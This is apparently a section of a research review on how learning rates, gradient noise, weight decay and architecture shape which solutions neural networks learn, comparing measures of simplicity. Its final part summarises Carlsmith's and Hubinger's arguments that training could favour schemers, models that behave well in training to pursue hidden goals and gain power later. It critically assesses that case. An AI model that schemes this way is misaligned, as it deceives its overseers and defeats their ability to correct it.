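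A small circuit may reflect the training method as much as the task. In networks trained on modular addition, with 2,048 neurons in the first hidden layer, researchers removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and stopped just before test accuracy fell below 95%. On average, 73 neurons remained in the standard network and 171 in the equalized one. In a network with a decaying scale on each neuron, 18 remained. All three had learned the same rule, so none of these numbers is the size that modular addition requires.

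The measured size of a circuit also depends on how it is measured. When the researchers pruned the equalized network by outgoing weight, 1,692 neurons remained instead of 171. In networks of 256 neurons, AdamW spread the outgoing weights far more evenly than Adam with coupled decay did, but careful pruning left about the same number of neurons in both, 77 and 70.

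## Learning rate, schedules and gradient noise

Lyle and colleagues triggered grokking by raising the learning rate, so the rate affects when a network generalizes. It can also affect which solution the network ends up with, because an optimizer that takes large steps cannot stay at some of the solutions that fit the data.

### Why large steps rule out sharp solutions

With a single weight, gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$. With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction, and the steepest direction sets the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a loss with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The limit is then a learning rate of 0.1. Starting at a distance of 1 in both directions:

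| Learning rate | Multiplier ($1-\eta h$) in the steep direction | Steep distance after 20 steps | Shallow distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 38 | 0.10 |

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A higher learning rate lowers the limit on sharpness, which leaves only flatter solutions.

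Minibatches can lower the limit further. Suppose that in some direction half the training examples have a curvature of 20 and half have a curvature of 0, all with the same minimum. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a rate of 0.2. At a rate of 0.15, SGD with one example at a time multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −2 or 1. The squared displacement grows 2.5-fold per step on average, while full-batch gradient descent would halve the distance to the minimum at every step.

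### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent usually runs into this limit. In one small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached $2/0.01 = 200$. The weights then swung back and forth more and more widely along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed near 200, and the loss kept falling over longer periods. The researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

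Without the limit, the sharpness would have kept rising. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness immediately rose again until it was near 300. In a larger image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Large steps therefore keep training in flatter regions than small steps would.

Damian, Nichani and Lee proposed an explanation in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). A loss with two weights, $L = \tfrac12 y x^2$, shows the main idea. Here $y$ is the curvature in the direction of $x$, and gradient descent gives

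$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \tfrac{\eta}{2}x_t^2 .$$

When $y$ is above $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows. Since $x^2$ is positive whether $x$ is positive or negative, each of these steps lowers $y$. Once $y$ falls below $2/\eta$, $x$ shrinks. In a real network, the rest of the loss then pushes the sharpness up again, and the cycle repeats. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) analyzed another simple function and showed why training on it ends with a sharpness close to $2/\eta$.

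With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below $2/\eta$. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient reaches this limit instead. The learning rate still limits curvature, but measuring only the sharpness of the full loss can miss this.

### Flatness and the scale of the weights

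A flatter solution can use the same mechanism as a sharper one. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs $uvx$ and is trained to output 1 at $x=1$ with the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Any weights with $uv=1$ fit, and their sharpness is $u^2+v^2$. The sharpness is 2 at $(1,\,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although both networks compute the same function. We therefore can't tell from sharpness alone how a network will behave on new inputs.

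A network can also become flatter just by becoming more confident. The second derivative of the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is 0.105 at a margin of 2 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4. Cohen and colleagues use this to explain why sharpness often drops late in training with cross-entropy, and they do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

The evidence linking flatness to generalization is also mixed. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2022 study by Kaur and others in which full-batch gradient descent with large steps found flat solutions that generalized poorly.

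However, rescaling does not remove the stability limit, because the optimizer acts on the actual weights. Suppose the network must output a positive number $c$ instead of 1. The sharpness $u^2+v^2$ is then at least $2c$ for any $u$ and $v$ whose product is $c$, so a learning rate above $1/c$ is too large for every version of that function. At a rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent can't settle on a solution if $c$ is above 10. A large learning rate can therefore select a flatter version of the same function or exclude the function altogether, and a measurement of sharpness doesn't show which happened.

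### Changing the order of learning

The learning rate can also affect the final network by changing what the network learns first. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) constructed data with two kinds of pattern. In the informal version of their result, 20% of examples contain only a broad pattern, 20% only a compact one, and 60% both.

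The broad pattern consists of noisy points that a flat boundary can separate. It is easy to fit, but a network needs many examples to locate the boundary accurately. The compact pattern consists of three nearly identical directions, and the middle one has the opposite label from the outer two. No flat boundary can separate the middle direction from the others, so this pattern is harder to fit, but a network with suitably placed ReLU neurons can memorize it from few examples.

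With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the compact pattern. It then answers correctly on the 80% of examples that contain this pattern, and their gradients become tiny, so it learns the broad pattern from only the other 20%. With a large learning rate, noise keeps changing which inputs activate each neuron, which disrupts the precise arrangement that the compact pattern requires. The network therefore learns the broad pattern first, from the full 80% of examples that contain it, and learns the compact pattern after the rate drops.

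Li and colleagues proved that the order in which a network learns the two patterns changes its test error. Let $p$ be the share of examples with only the broad pattern, which is small in the theorem, and let $\kappa = \sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, so $\kappa$ is 0.1 with 100 examples per dimension. The test error is at least of order $p$ with a small learning rate throughout, but at most of order $p\kappa$, up to a logarithmic factor, with a large initial rate. The small-rate network reaches an equal or lower training loss, so undertraining does not explain its higher test error. The proof requires a very wide two-layer network with separate neurons for the two patterns, and it uses artificial Gaussian noise instead of minibatch noise.

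They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, whose values depended on the class, to the center of many images. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% showed both a photograph and a patch. One network started with a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to 0.004 after 30 of 60 epochs, and another trained at 0.004 throughout. The table compares their accuracy on photographs without patches with that of networks trained only on such photographs:

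| Training images | Large rate, then small | Small rate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 photographs, no patches | 90% | 83% |
| Photographs and patches | 87.6% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 photographs, no patches | 76% | 65% |

The patches lowered the small-rate network's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the other network's by only about 2. The small-rate network did little better than one trained on 10,000 photographs, as if it had learned almost nothing from the photographs with patches. On images with patches, the two networks differed by less than 3 points, so an ordinary test would not have shown most of the difference.

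Li and colleagues added noise inside the small-rate network and later reduced it, which raised accuracy on clean photographs to 81.4%. Noise alone closed about two thirds of the gap, which supports their claim that noise delays learning the patch.

### How gradient noise removes features

Noise can also shrink parts of a network that would otherwise grow. Suppose a weight grows by 50% in half of all steps and shrinks by 40% in the other half. On average, it grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies it by $1.5\times 0.6 = 0.9$, so in a typical run it shrinks toward zero. This happens only if the noise is proportional to the weight, and so disappears at zero.

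Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that large steps keep SGD's noise strong. This noise depends on the size of the network's errors, so it normally fades as the network fits its data. With large steps, the weights instead bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, so the loss stops falling and the noise continues to shrink features the data don't require. When the learning rate drops, the network fits the data with the features that remain.

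In a simple linear network with 200 inputs, only 20 of which mattered, a longer phase of large steps gave a sparser solution and a lower test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not find the sparsest solution, so large steps were not enough without noise. In another test, a three-layer network with ten neurons per hidden layer was trained on the outputs of a network with two per hidden layer. Runs with different learning rates all reached a training loss of about 0.001, but those with a longer phase of large steps had a lower test loss and used fewer distinct features.

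Deep image classifiers trained without weight decay showed a similar pattern. In a late layer, about 50 to 60% of features were active and distinct for a typical image after training with small steps, compared with 10 to 20% after training with large steps. Test error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues left open whether the sparser features caused the improvement.

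*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise can remove whole neurons. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, the neuron receives no gradient and stays at zero. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Noise can pull a network toward these states even when this raises the training loss.

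They calculated the effect for the two-layer linear network described earlier, in which gradient descent learns strong components before weak ones. While component $k$ is still small, its typical size $\sigma_k$ changes as

$$\sigma_k \propto e^{(2s_k-\eta\zeta^2)\,t},$$

where $s_k$ is its strength in the data, $\zeta$ measures the gradient noise, and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Components with $s_k < \eta\zeta^2/2$ therefore shrink. With $\zeta^2 = 20$, a component of strength 0.5 shrinks at a learning rate of 0.1 but grows at 0.01. In 100 steps at the higher rate, it typically shrinks by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. It then needs about 1,250 steps at the lower rate to regain its original size. The longer the high-rate phase, the longer the network takes to learn weak components afterward, and many of these may be noise.

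This formula assumes uncorrelated inputs, noise of a particular form, and starting weights that line up with the data. But Chen and colleagues found the predicted pattern in image classifiers. Training loss and test accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Networks that stayed at this rate longer nevertheless had fewer independent neurons, and they reached higher test accuracy after the rate fell to 0.01.

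The results for batch size fit the theory less well. Halving the batch size should have the same effect on noise as doubling the learning rate. In the experiments, higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, but changing the batch size had no consistent effect, so noise may explain only part of the learning rate's effect. Fewer independent neurons also need not mean a different mechanism, as the pruned modular addition networks showed.

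### Large learning rates and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested whether the learning rate changes which features a network uses. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit's color usually matched its class, but 2.5% of the training images had the color of another class. In the test images, color and class were unrelated. The researchers trained most networks with a constant learning rate and no penalty on the weights until they classified every training image correctly.

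Higher learning rates gave higher test accuracy until training became unstable. On the colored digits, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple network, 23 for an 18-layer one and 31 for a 50-layer one. The effects were similar on other artificial datasets, on photographs of faces and birds, and with Adam. When accuracy, ease of pruning and use of the intended feature were considered together, a high learning rate in an 18-layer network did about as well as other interventions or better, including a method that explicitly seeks flat minima.

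They attribute the effect to the few examples on which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer. Early in training, the network relies on color and gets these examples wrong. A high learning rate makes its logits grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong. If these examples make up 2.5% of a two-class training set, they contribute about 10% of the loss when their margins are −1 and the other examples' margins are 1, and about 85% when the margins are −4 and 4. Large updates then weaken the neurons that rely on color. With a small learning rate, the network is more likely to keep using color and memorize the exceptions.

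Across networks, test accuracy closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Barsbey and colleagues also found learning rates that improved accuracy and made networks easier to prune without making their activations sparser. Sparse features therefore seem to be a by-product of large learning rates rather than the cause of the better accuracy.

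Learning more from exceptions can also do harm. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks with full-batch gradient descent. When it reached the edge of stability, they continued one copy at the same learning rate and another at half that rate. At equal values of $\eta t$, the copy that stayed at the edge had a lower loss on mislabeled images and on images altered to be very unusual, but a higher loss on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes.

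A group of images benefited from the edge if its combined gradient pointed along the steepest direction and stayed large. Moving the unusual images in random directions instead of a shared one largely removed their advantage. With cross-entropy loss, their gradients shrank once the network had learned them, and only the wrongly labeled images still benefited.

These results are compatible with those of Barsbey and colleagues. In both, a high learning rate made networks learn more from examples they got badly wrong. This improves generalization when those examples reveal the intended feature, but it makes the network memorize errors sooner when their labels are wrong.

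Robustness may also depend on which group of images benefits. In a preliminary test on cats and dogs with one random seed, Kwag and colleagues found that staying at the edge of stability made the network more robust to small adversarial changes when images near the class boundary dominated the steepest direction, but that the lower learning rate worked better when unusual images dominated it.

### Separating the learning rate from training length and decay

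A run with a different learning rate usually differs in other ways too. After the same number of steps, it may have reached a different training loss, and it has also applied a different amount of weight decay. With decoupled decay that scales with the learning rate, the total shrinkage is

$$\prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, 10,000 steps of weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 90% of their initial size at a learning rate of 0.0001 and to 37% at 0.001. Comparing learning rates at fixed $\lambda$ therefore also changes the total decay.

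The experiments control for these differences to varying degrees. Andriushchenko and colleagues used no weight decay in their main tests, and in the three-layer network they also matched the final training loss, so theirs is the clearest evidence that the learning rate itself affects generalization. Barsbey and colleagues matched training accuracy in most runs, but networks with perfect accuracy can still differ in loss and margin. Li and colleagues matched the number of epochs in their image experiment. Kwag and colleagues started both copies from the same weights, but at equal $\eta t$ the copy with half the learning rate had taken more steps.

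### Schedules for language models

In a common schedule for language models, the learning rate rises from a low value during warmup, stays constant for most of training, and then decays. Warmup allows high rates without early divergence, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that it also strengthens the effect of SGD's noise.

The shape of the schedule also affects the total decay. If the learning rate warms up over the first 4% of steps, stays at its peak, and then decays linearly to zero over the last 20%, it averages 88% of the peak. A cosine schedule with the same warmup averages 50%, because it starts lowering the rate right after warmup and reaches zero at the end. At the same peak rate and $\lambda$, the exponent in the formula above is about 1.8 times as large under the first schedule as under the cosine schedule.

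In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from language models with 43 to 787 million parameters, trained with AdamW. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions in which it curved downward, and simulated training at several learning rates. If a rate slightly above the real one made the simulation diverge, they counted the model as at the edge of stability.

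Many of the models were at the edge of stability while the learning rate was constant. They could leave it when the learning rate decayed, and after a large enough drop they did not return. Models trained with small batches were not at the edge for most of training. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulation diverged at about a tenth of the real rate, and the final loss was worse than at lower peaks. The loss also curved downward in some directions throughout training, so these models had not settled in a minimum.

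Since learning rate decay can move a model away from the edge of stability, the limit on sharpness during the constant phase doesn't directly determine how sharp the finished model is. A high constant rate could still have a lasting effect by changing what the model learns first, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, or by shrinking weak components, as in Chen and colleagues' theory. Cai and colleagues measured stability and loss, but not which mechanisms the models learned.

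Gradient noise also affects language models unevenly across directions. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang (2026) increased the batch size 16-fold partway through training, which left a gap in the loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in an equally large random set of directions barely helped. A single noise level therefore can't describe how batch size affects training. Because Dang's result concerns the loss, it doesn't show whether the sharp directions belong to particular mechanisms.

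## Whether different measures of simplicity agree

Earlier sections describe solutions as simple because they have small weights, few components or sparse features. These descriptions do not always pick out the same solution, so an argument that training favors simple goals depends on which one it uses. Five measures are common:

| Measure | A solution is simple if |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | small weights are enough to compute it |
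| Parameters used | few of its weights differ from zero |
| Program length | a short computer program computes the same function |
| Volume | a large share of all weight settings compute the same function |
| Computation steps | few elementary operations produce the answer |

Two networks can compute the same function with different norms or different numbers of parameters, so researchers assign each function the smallest value among all the weight settings that compute it. Varma and colleagues base their definition of circuit efficiency on the norm. Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. No algorithm can calculate it for every function, so experiments use substitutes, such as how far a compression method shrinks a list of the function's outputs.

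The two-weight model $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on the single example $1+1=2$, shows how two measures of simplicity can disagree. The weights $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both fit the example, but $(2, 0)$ is simpler by parameter count because it has only one nonzero weight, while $(1, 1)$ is simpler by weight norm (1.41 versus 2). For $2+3$, $(2, 0)$ gives 4 and $(1, 1)$ correctly gives 5.

Program length and the number of computation steps can also disagree. A program that calculates the first million binary digits of π is short but takes many steps to reach the late digits, while a program that stores those digits in a table is long but takes few steps to look one up.

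### Why random weights favor simple functions

The volume of a function is the probability $P(f)$ that a network with random weights computes it. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would generalize well, and the choice of optimizer would matter little.

The idea comes from Levin's coding theorem, which is about random programs. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular program of $K$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-K}$. By the theorem, the total probability of an output $x$ on a universal computer is $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. Outputs with short programs are therefore much more common.

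A neural network is not a universal computer, but a weaker result covers many ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived the bound

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is an estimate of the complexity, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, an output of complexity 20 can have a probability of up to about one in a million, and an output of complexity 40 at most about one in a trillion. For a network, the inputs to the map are the weights and the output is the function they compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied the idea to neural networks.

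Under the bound, a function with a large volume must be simple, but a simple function can still have a small volume. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that many outputs are far less likely than the coding theorem would predict. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, so these outputs have limited total probability.

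Volume also differs from the number of parameters used. In the two-weight model, a weight that must equal 0 is as constrained as one that must equal 2. Volume grows when weights can vary without changing the answers. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ weights fills $2^N$ times the volume, or about a million times for 20 weights. But a function's volume is the total volume of all the weight settings that compute it, so many sharp minima can together have as much volume as one flat minimum.

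### Comparing SGD with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume. Suppose someone draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only those that fit the training set $S$. The probability of ending up with a function $f$ that fits $S$ is then

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior, with $P(f)$ as the prior. They compared it with $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the share of SGD runs that end at $f$.

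Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times, stopping each run once the network fitted all the training images. They defined its function as its answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ possible functions. Drawing random weights until a network fitted all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they sampled a million functions from a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide random networks.

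The SGD and Gaussian process samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities for the same function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. They were similarly correlated when Adam and other optimizers were used, and when the data were film reviews or images of clothing. Mingard and colleagues (2020) concluded that the main bias exists before training, and that the optimizer, batch size and learning rate make smaller differences.

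However, the test is coarse. In both samples, the chance of getting several images wrong was close to the product of the chances of getting each one wrong. The agreement may therefore show mainly that networks trained with SGD and networks found by random sampling tend to misclassify the same images. The test could count two mechanisms as the same function if they differ only on unusual inputs, such as images with a misleading pixel.

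### An inbuilt Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simple explanations. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this preference to test whether it helps networks generalize. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. Their networks had ten layers with tanh activations, which are smooth and S-shaped. With these activations, larger random weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They estimated the prior over functions from 100 million random weight settings and measured complexity by compression.

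The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a preference for simplicity has to be strong to have much effect. If each function has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, all the functions of complexity $K$ together have probability proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the growth in the number of functions cancels the fall in each function's probability, so complexities of 20 and 40 are equally likely. With $\alpha=0.5$, a complexity of 40 is about 1,000 times as likely as one of 20, even though each simple function is still more likely than each complex one.

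With a weight scale of 1, the measured prior was nearly flat across complexities. With a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings. The networks with smaller initial weights generalized much better when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

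Mingard and colleagues (2025) predicted the complexity of the trained networks without simulating any training. They multiplied the prior by the chance that a function fits $m$ random examples, $(1-\epsilon)^m$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of all inputs the function gets wrong. The predictions matched the main trends, which supports the explanation based on the prior over the alternative that large initial weights hurt by making training lazy.

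Larger initial weights also raised test error on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where the researchers could not calculate the full prediction. They aimed to explain why large networks generalize at all, and they expect SGD to add useful biases, particularly through feature learning.

### What the optimizer adds

Randomly sampling weights until they fit the training data gives much lower test accuracy than SGD when there is very little data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained small image networks with SGD to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. They also drew random weights until they had 2,000 networks that fitted the same images. Chiang and others had earlier found that the two methods performed similarly. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result using the earlier study's initial weights, with 83.6% test accuracy for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling.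 Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, and SGD almost stopped. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling did not improve.

Starting SGD from networks found by random sampling nearly always raised test accuracy, so SGD was moving toward solutions that generalized better than most solutions by volume. Widening the networks helped SGD but not random sampling, which suggests the benefit comes from the optimizer. Adding layers hurt random sampling and often SGD too, which suggests the architecture is responsible.

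Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used more data. Each weight in their networks was either $+1$ or $-1$. A random walk through the weight settings, steered toward rarely visited combinations of training and test accuracy, let them estimate how many settings produce each combination. For their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the data with the accuracy after full-batch training with Adam. The last column is calculated from their accuracies:

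| Dataset | Training images | Random (%) | Trained (%) | Gap (points) | Random error ÷ trained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

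Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the dataset grows. That would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and others, in which typical solutions on larger datasets often generalized as well as those found by SGD. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but on MNIST with 600 images, random sampling still makes more than twice as many errors as the optimizer. That ratio is higher than it was with 30 images, so the advantage has not clearly shrunk there.

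The answer also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

### Architecture as the source of the preference

Three measures of complexity closely tracked one another in *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024). The the paper gave networks random weights and measured, across a grid of inputs, how rapidly their outputs varied, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well they compressed. It also found that not every architecture favors simple functions.

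Random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as weight size or depth increased. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Width did not affect complexity. Untrained GPT-2 models also produced fairly simple sequences, and how simple they were depended on the activation function.

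These differences persisted after training. In one task, networks received several whole numbers and had to decide whether the remainder of their sum, after division by a modulus, fell in the lower half of its range. ReLU networks could fit the training data for moduli of 10, 7 and 4 but generalized only for 10. With a smaller modulus, the answer switches more often as the sum grows. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers tuned the scale of the signals.

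The same scale affected which feature a network used when both a digit and a colored band predicted the label. Networks biased toward very simple functions relied on the color, and reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate scale.

A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), learned a new activation function for each task, across more than 20 datasets. For image classification, the learned activations barely improved on ReLU, and some closely resembled GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. They helped more for regression and tabular data, usually by letting the network compute more complex functions. They could also eliminate the delay before generalization in grokking tasks. On photographs of house numbers, networks with the same measured complexity differed in accuracy, so complexity alone did not capture the relevant bias.

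### Proofs about norm, program length and steps

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a link between three of the measures for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$. As functions become more complex, the smallest weights that can compute them satisfy

$$S(f)\cdot\frac{\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \to 1, \qquad S(f) = \min_{\theta}\sum_i \left|\frac{\theta_i}{\delta}\right|^p .$$

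The minimum is over all weight settings $\theta$ that compute $f$. With $p=2$, $S(f)$ is the smallest squared weight norm, in units of $\delta^2$. For very complex functions, $S(f)$ is close to the program length divided by the logarithm of that length.

Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. A short program can then describe the network by listing their positions, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for each of $n$ nonzero weights. Conversely, a network can store a program in the positions of weights of size $\delta$, and a program of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 of them.

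The theorem does not determine the ranking of two small functions, like those in the two-weight example. It also concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach. The theorem is also hard to extend to volume. Musat proved that, for infinitely wide versions of these transformers with independent random weights, either networks with small norms almost never occur or almost no network ever produces an output.

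*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) measures computation steps by the number of logic gates needed to approximate a function, and relates this number to a norm on the parameters of a residual network. The norm weights each parameter by its influence on the output. The link is loose, because if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing the norm guarantees only a circuit of about a million. It also applies only to functions whose gate count grows faster than $1/\epsilon^2$ as the allowed error $\epsilon$ shrinks. Jacot suggests that training approximately minimizes circuit size, but the theorem does not prove it.

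### Which links have support

| Measures | Support | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and program length | An upper bound, plus measurements using compression | Small random networks, mainly with ReLU or small tanh weights |
| Norm, parameters used and program length | A proof | Repeated-layer transformers with fixed precision, as complexity grows |
| Norm and computation steps | A proof, up to squaring the circuit size | Residual networks, with a different norm from the one weight decay penalizes |
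| Norm and volume | Assumed | – |

The lack of a link between norm and volume matters because weight decay acts on the norm. Random sampling covers only a narrow range of norms. With a million independent normal weights of standard deviation 0.03, the norm is almost always within 0.1 of 30. Volume therefore measures how common a function is among networks of nearly equal norm, while weight decay can move a network to a much smaller norm. None of these studies measured both the volume and the smallest norm for each of two competing mechanisms, such as the lookup table and the trigonometric rule for modular addition.

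## Arguments from simplicity about undesired goals

If training favors simple solutions, it may also favor simple goals, and the simplest goal may not be the one the developers intended. Some AI safety researchers therefore argue that training is likely to produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as a means to a different goal of its own. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) restricts the term to models that do this to gain power later, for themselves or other AI systems. He puts the probability of a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

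Because a schemer and a model with the intended goal can both behave perfectly in training, these arguments turn on inductive biases.

### A simple goal inside a complicated model

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of model that would all do well in training:

| Model | Goal it has to store | Extra reasoning in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The intended goal in full | None |
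| Corrigibly aligned | Where to find the intended goal, such as in the developers' wishes | A little, to work out what those wishes are |
| Deceptively aligned (a schemer) | Any long-term goal | Working out that good behavior now will serve that goal later |

His argument that a simplicity bias favors schemers has five premises:

1. Training covers such varied situations that only a model that fully understands the intended goal can do well.
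2. A model consists of a world model (its knowledge of how the world works), an optimization procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself.
3. All the candidates need the same world model and optimization procedure, so only their goals make one simpler than another.
4. The intended goal is complicated, while many long-term goals are simple, and any of them would motivate good behavior in training.
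5. Training favors the candidate with the simplest algorithm.

Hubinger calls a model simple if a short program could carry out its computation. Suppose the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to write down and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. A more complicated task lengthens only the description of the intended goal, so he expects training to favor schemers once the task is complicated enough. He is less worried about models that only learn to predict text, because prediction is a simple goal.

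Hubinger does not know how large the gap is in practice. He suggests that a modest change to training might close a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

The last premise is that training favors the simplest algorithm. The experiments on weight decay support a narrower claim, that among mechanisms that fit the data equally well, decay tends to favor the one that needs smaller weights. Musat's theorem connects small weights to short programs, but only under narrow conditions. The experiments do not test whether a model stores its goal separately from its knowledge, because a network that adds numbers has no such parts to compare.

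### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity that he thinks Hubinger sometimes conflates: program length, which depends on the programming language, and the number of parameters used. He prefers to count parameters because a network has a limited number of them, and any it doesn't need for representing the goal could help it earn more reward in other ways.

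He also warns against calling a model simple just because training is likely to produce it. The claim that training favors simple models would then be true by definition. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the related point that every predictor has some simplicity bias, so an explanation must first identify which one.

Even if networks have a simplicity bias, it may not extend to their goals. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that showing that a network has the bias does not yet explain why the bias is a good one. One explanation for why it helps networks generalize is that real-world patterns tend to be simple. Carlsmith argues that this explanation is weaker for goals, because the world contains no true goal that a simple guess would be more likely to match.

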